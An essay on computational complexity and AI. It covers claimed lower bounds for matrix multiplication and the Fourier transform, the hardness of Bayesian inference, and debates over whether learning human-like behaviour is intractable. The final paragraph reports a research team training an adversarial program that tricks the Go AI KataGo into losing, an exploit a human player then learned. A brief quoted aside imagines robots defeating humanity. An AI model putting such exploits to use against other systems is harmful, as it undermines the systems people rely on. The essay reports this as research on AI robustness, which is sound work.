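According to kv.by, Anthropic's bounds also cover circuits that approximate the polynomials. In this field, that usually means a circuit whose constants depend on a small number ε and whose output approaches the polynomial as ε shrinks to zero. Suppose we want to build x²y by adding multiples of cubes, such as x³ or (x + 2y)³. An exact formula needs three cubes, but two are enough to get as close as we like:

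((x + εy)³ − x³) / 3ε = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3

For x = 2, y = 5 and ε = 0.001, this gives about 20.05 instead of 20. Theorists have used this trick to speed up matrix multiplication since the late 1970s. If Anthropic's claim is right, the trick does not help with the permanent.

Estimating the number of job assignments to within 1 per cent takes much less computation than counting them exactly. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that, with high probability, estimates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within any chosen percentage. It starts with an n × n matrix of 1s, whose permanent is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and gradually lowers the entries that should be 0. At each stage it samples assignments at random to estimate the ratio of the new permanent to the previous one. At the end it multiplies the starting permanent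 by all these ratios.

The samples come from a random walk that changes an assignment one small step at a time. Between complete assignments, the walk has to pass through incomplete ones, which leave one worker without a job. These can vastly outnumber the complete assignments, so the algorithm also adjusts a set of weights to keep the walk from spending nearly all its time among them. Later versions take about n⁷ steps, which is slow for large matrices, but computing the permanent exactly is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda found this approximation without AI.

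The method fails with even one negative entry. Increasing the top-left entry of the example by x changes the permanent from 10 to 10 + 4x, where 4 is the permanent of the matrix left after deleting the first row and column. The new permanent is zero when x = −2.5, so the original permanent is 2.5 times the smaller matrix's permanent, or 10.

Suppose a program could estimate every permanent to within a factor of two, whatever the signs of the entries. Its estimates would always have the right sign, so one could find the x that makes the permanent zero by repeatedly halving a range. This x gives the ratio of the original permanent to that of a smaller matrix. Repeating the process on smaller and smaller matrices, with some care where a permanent is zero, eventually leaves a single number, from which one can calculate the exact permanent of the original. Even a rough estimate is therefore as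 hard to obtain as the exact value. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda's algorithm can't be used here because the search makes the changed entry negative, as in the example, where the top-left entry becomes −1.5.

Typical matrices with mixed signs may be just as hard. Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov studied matrices of random complex numbers because their permanents determine the probabilities of different outcomes when photons pass through a network of mirrors and beam splitters. They conjectured that these permanents are hard to estimate and, separately, that they are rarely much smaller than their typical size. Aaronson mentions that Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung have announced a proof of the second conjecture. If the proof is correct, an error that is small compared with the typical permanent is usually also small compared with the permanent being estimated. The proof does not show that estimates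 this accurate are hard to find.

### Matrix multiplication

Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a tool that Volker Strassen developed to study matrix multiplication, one of the main operations in graphics, scientific computing and AI. The standard method computes each entry of the product by multiplying matching numbers in a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, then adding the results. An n × n product has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, so the total is n³.

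In 1969, Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply the same steps to larger matrices by dividing each one into quarters and treating the quarters as numbers. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. The table shows later progress and the number of multiplications for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

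| Year | Exponent | Multiplications at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3 | 10¹² |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| 2024 | 2.371 | 3.1 × 10⁹ |
| October 2026 (claimed) | 2.25 | 10⁹ |

Of these faster methods, only Strassen's is used in practice, because the later ones have such large constant factors that they save time only on matrices far too large to store. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's October algorithm avoids this problem.

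The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the product has n² entries. Many specialists expected better algorithms to come arbitrarily close to 2. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this, but he was sceptical because he saw no strong argument either way. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent can't be lower than 9/4, which would make the October algorithm's exponent the best possible.

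The argument relies on a seemingly unrelated task, checking whether a list contains a repeated element. It starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring elements, as Kasanmascheff describes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into one smaller network. Repeating the compression would leave fewer parts than the task needs, according to a lower bound in the same paper. This is the circuit bound that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026).

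*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the paper's explicit lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, rounded up, not counting additions. For 4 × 4 matrices the bound is 12, whereas the best known method for complex numbers, which AlphaEvolve found in 2025, uses 48. At n = 1,000, the bound is about 2.8 million, whereas the standard method uses a billion multiplications. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that use far fewer multiplications at practical sizes.

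Reports disagree about how much of this the computer has checked. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* states that the Lean proof covers only circuits without division, while Kasanmascheff reports that it establishes the exponent even with division. This difference matters little for the exponent over the real or complex numbers, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help much with polynomials of low degree. Kasanmascheff adds that the explicit bound for each size has no Lean proof, and cites a search on 26 November that found no published assessment by outside mathematicians. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*.

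In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun posted a preprint that contradicts OpenAI's result. He claims that the exponent is 2, using a construction that approximates the product by simpler formulas and then recovers the exact result. The Lean certificate makes an error in Sun's preprint much more likely, provided that the certificate's formal statement means what OpenAI says it does.

OpenAI's limit applies to exact products. The product of two n-by-n matrices is a sum of n pieces, each built from one column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second. A program can approximate the product by picking some pieces at random, adding them and scaling up the total. Getting the error down to around 1 per cent takes about 10,000 pieces, however many rows the matrices have. For matrices with a million rows, this is a hundred times less work than the standard method. But the 1 per cent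 is relative to the overall magnitude of the entries in the two matrices, so if positive and negative terms mostly cancel in the product, the estimate may be useless.

### A faster Fourier transform

The same batch of papers contains a shortcut for the Fourier transform that few people expected. The transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. Each strength is a weighted sum of all the samples, so computing them directly takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into those in odd and even positions, transforms each half separately and reuses the results for every frequency. This takes about N log N steps, and nobody improved on that growth rate for 60 years.

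In October, OpenAI claimed an algorithm that lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. The November paper lowers it to any value above 1/2. Kasanmascheff explains that the new method shares work between outputs, predicts many values with little computation and then corrects the errors, so the final answer is exact. The paper also claims a lower bound of a constant times N√(log N), which nearly matches the algorithm. OpenAI has formalised both bounds in Lean, but they have not been peer reviewed.

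For about a million samples, log₂ N is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Even if the new method had no overhead, it would be only four or five times as fast as the old one, and its repairs could easily slow it down by more than that. It may also be less accurate on real hardware. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that circuits cannot improve on N log N by more than a constant factor if the numbers they multiply by stay below a fixed size. The new circuits must therefore use larger multipliers as N grows, and these can magnify rounding errors.

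## Inference and learning: whether approximation can be assumed

Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, but the new lower bound on it is too weak to restrict the networks people build. Another argument for a limit on AI is that an intelligent system must infer what is probably true from incomplete evidence and learn from examples, and both tasks are NP-hard in general. People do both well enough to get by, which many researchers take as a sign that good approximations exist.

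### The most probable explanation

A reading lamp won't come on, and the neighbour's windows are dark too. There may be a power cut, which has a 2 per cent probability on any evening, or a blown fuse, which has a 5 per cent probability. Either would certainly keep the lamp off. With neither, the lamp fails 10 per cent of the time, usually because the bulb is dead. The neighbour's windows are always dark in a power cut, and 30 per cent of the time without one.

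These numbers define a Bayesian network, which links causes to their effects and gives each variable a table of probabilities that depend only on its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries gives the joint probability of each explanation and the two observations. Dividing each product by their total, 0.0626, gives the probability of that explanation given the observations.

| Power cut | Blown fuse | Probability together with the observations | Probability given the observations |
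|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0279 | 44.6% |
| No | Yes | 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.0147 | 23.5% |
| Yes | No | 0.02 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.0190 | 30.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.02 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.0010 | 1.6% |

The most probable explanation is that neither has happened, so the householder should try a new bulb.

A Bayesian network stores knowledge compactly. With 100 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes, its probability tables need at most 800 numbers. But 100 hypotheses, each true or false, give 2¹⁰⁰ possible explanations, and nobody knows a fast way to find the best one in every network.

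One can prove that this problem is NP-hard by translating a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable of the formula becomes a hypothesis with probability 1/2, and further variables record whether each clause is true and whether all of them are. If we observe that all the clauses are true, the only explanations with nonzero probability are the assignments that satisfy the formula. An algorithm that found an explanation even a millionth as probable as the best one would therefore solve 3-SAT.

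Estimating the probability of a single hypothesis is no easier. Always answering "50 per cent" is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. If a program's estimates were always off by less than 50 points, we could use it to estimate the probability that the formula's first variable is true, given that all the clauses are. The estimate would be above 50 per cent if every satisfying assignment makes the variable true, and below if every one makes it false. We could set the variable accordingly, add its value to the observations and repeat the process for the next variable. This would find a satisfying assignment if one exists.

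The obvious way to approximate is to simulate the network many times and keep the runs that match the observations. In the lamp example, about six runs in a hundred match. With 20 independent observations, each with a probability of 10 per cent, only about one run in 10²⁰ would match. Better sampling methods avoid much of this waste on many networks, but no fast method can avoid it on all of them unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

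### What a claim of approximation has to include

Cognitive scientists use Bayesian networks to model vision, language and how people understand one another. Critics object that a brain can't solve NP-hard problems, and the modellers usually answer that it approximates the solution. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) calls this answer mathematically unfounded. The paper cites proofs that it is NP-hard to find the most probable explanation, one whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

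Kwisthout and colleagues accept that brains probably use quick, inexact methods, and that approximation programs often run fast and do well. They say the programs succeed because they are run on only some of the networks that the models allow. The models leave out whatever makes those networks easy, and a modeller has to identify it before claiming that the computation is feasible.

Inference is easy in networks with low treewidth, whose links form something close to a tree. The simplest case is a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before. A program can move along the chain and, for each value of the current variable, keep only the best explanation so far that ends in that value. With yes-or-no variables, it stores two explanations at a time, however long the chain is. A network of treewidth w needs tables with about 2^(w+1) entries, which is 64 for treewidth 5 but more than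 10¹⁸ for treewidth 60. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* notes that even finding the best order in which to process the variables is NP-hard, though fast methods exist when the treewidth is small. The result is exact, so the speed comes entirely from restricting the inputs to networks with low treewidth.

Anyone who claims that an approximation is good enough should therefore state what counts as close, which inputs the method handles, and why real inputs are of that kind. The lamp example shows why the definition of "close" matters. A power cut is about two thirds as probable as the best explanation, so it is a fair approximation by that measure, but it would lead the householder to call the electricity company instead of changing the bulb.

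Engineers can answer all three questions for mobile phones. A 5G phone uses approximate Bayesian inference on networks with very high treewidth to correct errors in the data it receives. Here "close" means that nearly every block of data comes out exactly right. The method works when the noise is below a certain level, and real inputs are suitable because engineers designed the codes for this method.

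Requiring a stated restriction on the inputs in every case would be too strict. Nobody can say precisely which formulas are easy for SAT solvers, or which property of natural proteins makes their shapes predictable, yet the programs work. Tests on real inputs can replace a stated restriction, but only for inputs similar to those tested. The argument for requiring a restriction is strongest when someone claims that a good approximation must exist for a problem where nobody has tested one.

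### A theorem about learning to be human-like

Thirteen years later, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

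She has to find a program, within some limit on its size, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in a given situation, a random choice is human-like 1 per cent of the time. The program's margin over chance can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial, such as 1/n² for situations of n bits. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her probability of finding one also shrinks no faster than that.

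The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of random strings with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved the hardness result that van Rooij and colleagues use, which answered a question that had been open since 1990. Their argument then runs as follows:

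1. Suppose a fast learning method for Dr Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times and test each resulting program on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found something better than chance.

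The learning method would thus solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Unless NP has fast randomised algorithms, no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They accept that current systems look impressive, but attribute this to insufficiently rigorous tests. They consider their result a lower limit on the real difficulty, because a real engineer has worse data than Dr Ingenia and needs to do much better than chance.

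### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to learn anything from the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof works only if the method can learn from every source of examples that a fast program could generate. It therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from all such sources, which theorists already believed because of cryptography.

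He replaces "human behaviour" with other tasks to show the problem. The same proof would show that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though researchers did so in 2012. It would even show that nobody can train a program to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for example, and a learning method can be designed to suit such structure. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to claiming that a particular 3-SAT formula is hard to solve because 3-SAT is NP-hard. The same point undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower limit, because although Dr Ingenia's perfect data makes her task easier than a real engineer's, having to cope with every possible source of data makes it harder.

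One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some of their behaviour must be hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be easy if the data includes the intermediate steps. If the data leaves out a secret key, nobody can predict the encrypted message, but a human-like AI wouldn't need to, because another person couldn't either. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible.

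His objection is correct, and the theorem has a second gap. It limits the size of the program the method may produce. A method allowed to produce a much larger program might do better than chance even when no small program does, and the fourth step would then fail. Engineers routinely train networks far larger than the smallest that would work. The results on learning and cryptography don't have this gap, since they cover any output that predicts well.

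The conclusion about decoys is also hard to reconcile with existing systems, because the theorem's standard is so low. A language model choosing the next word at random from 100,000 possibilities, only one of which is right, would succeed 0.001 per cent of the time. Current models do far better than that on new text written by people. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with the length of the situation, so success at any fixed length doesn't refute it. But in that case the theorem also doesn't rule out success at the lengths people deal with.

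They also write that realistic situations would take an astronomical amount of time and data. NP-hardness doesn't imply this, even if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, because a running time can outgrow every polynomial and still be manageable at realistic sizes. The exponential time hypothesis would have supported a stronger statement, but specialists are now reviewing AI-produced proofs that it is false.

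Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This inference is hasty, because intractability describes how difficulty grows with size, and evolution solved one instance of one size, using a planet of organisms and billions of years. Its success shows that the task is possible with a very large but finite amount of trial and error, but not how much of that a learning method can avoid.

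### The case that complexity rarely matters

The essayist Gwern makes the broadest case against such limits in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The essay responds mainly to the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that AI will not rapidly become far more capable than people because most interesting problems get much harder as they grow. One of Naam's examples, written before AlphaFold, was protein folding. Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of steps and considers each one doubtful or false: most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so even the best system can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, which brings only slightly greater rewards, and these have only small effects in the long run.

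Gwern argues against the first link by citing familiar ways around hardness, such as relying on typical instances or accepting a slightly worse answer. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest.

People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor. Another of Gwern's examples is the US National Security Agency, which has read encrypted messages by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and getting weaknesses built into software. The difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important influences on a system's security.

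The second link omits constant factors. Complexity theory is designed to leave out differences in hardware and programming, which can make one system thousands of times faster than another. An AI could also acquire more computers. Gwern quotes Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as machines, so robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need better heuristics than ours.

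Small advantages can have large effects, contrary to the assumption behind the last two links. In 2016, the best chess program had a rating of 3358, compared with a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. Under the rating formula, the program would be expected to score about 94 per cent of the points in a game against him. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A delivery company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot from routes that were 1 per cent shorter. Extra neurons also seem to bring diminishing returns, but people, who have about 113 times as many as cats, have transformed the planet. An AI could also run as millions of copies, which would matter even if no copy were cleverer than a person.

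Gwern argues convincingly that complexity theory doesn't make powerful AI impossible or unimportant, but the argument gives much less support to the claim that every hard problem has a good approximation. With a million times more computing power, an exhaustive search that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about 20 more items, though one that takes 1.02ⁿ steps can handle nearly 700 more. The value of 20 more items depends on the problem. Slightly shorter routes save a company money immediately, but an attacker who can factor slightly longer numbers than anyone else gains nothing until those numbers are as long as the keys in use. The spy agency's methods are an effective way to read messages, but they don't make factoring any easier.

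### Optiland and its border

The Optiland that Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity allows for this exception, since it has most of the benefits of P = NP but leaves encryption unbroken. One of those benefits is easy learning. If P = NP and the exponent in the running time were small enough, a computer could quickly find the smallest program that fits a set of examples, and small programs that fit many examples tend to predict well. Training a neural network produces a large program that predicts well instead of finding the smallest one, and good prediction is usually the goal.

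Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, offers an explanation of why machine learning works so well yet doesn't break encryption. A language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol, based on the symbols so far. It can therefore represent only those sources of text for which these probabilities are easy to compute. Some sources lack this property even though their text is easy to produce. For example, it is easy to multiply two large random primes and write down the product followed by the smaller prime. The product determines every digit that follows, but predicting those digits requires factoring it. A model that can't factor the product can still give sensible probabilities for each digit.

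He proves a result for an extreme case, a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million bits, at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings ever occur. Yet among all models of polynomial size, the one that best fits the generator's output must assign almost the same probability to every string. By the measure used in training, this model needs about a million bits to describe a string that a 256-bit seed determines. The theorem assumes that the generator is secure and that the model gives every string a nonzero probability, as standard language models do.

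Fortnow argues that models get their strength from this restriction, because they treat whatever they can't compute as random. That suits translation or conversation, where several continuations are acceptable and a good probability estimate is useful. But an attacker needs the seed itself, and the best model reveals almost nothing about it.

The border could still move, because the security of RSA and of the lattice standards rests on unproved assumptions, and so does Fortnow's theorem.

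### Perfect play in Go

Gwern uses Go as an example of a problem that AI has mastered despite its complexity. Complexity theorists would reply that beating people at Go is a different problem from playing it perfectly. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that, under Japanese rules, deciding who wins from a given position on an n × n board is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so perfect play has none either, whether or not P = NP. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the usual 19 × 19 board, which has a fixed size, but that board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and nobody knows how to play perfectly on it.

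It is hard to tell how good an approximation the game-playing programs have found, though most players don't care because they only want to beat their opponents. There is no equivalent of the relaxation for maximum cut to show how much better the programs could play, and their ratings depend on which opponents they face.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to trick KataGo into losing large groups of stones that a competent amateur would have saved. It won more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.
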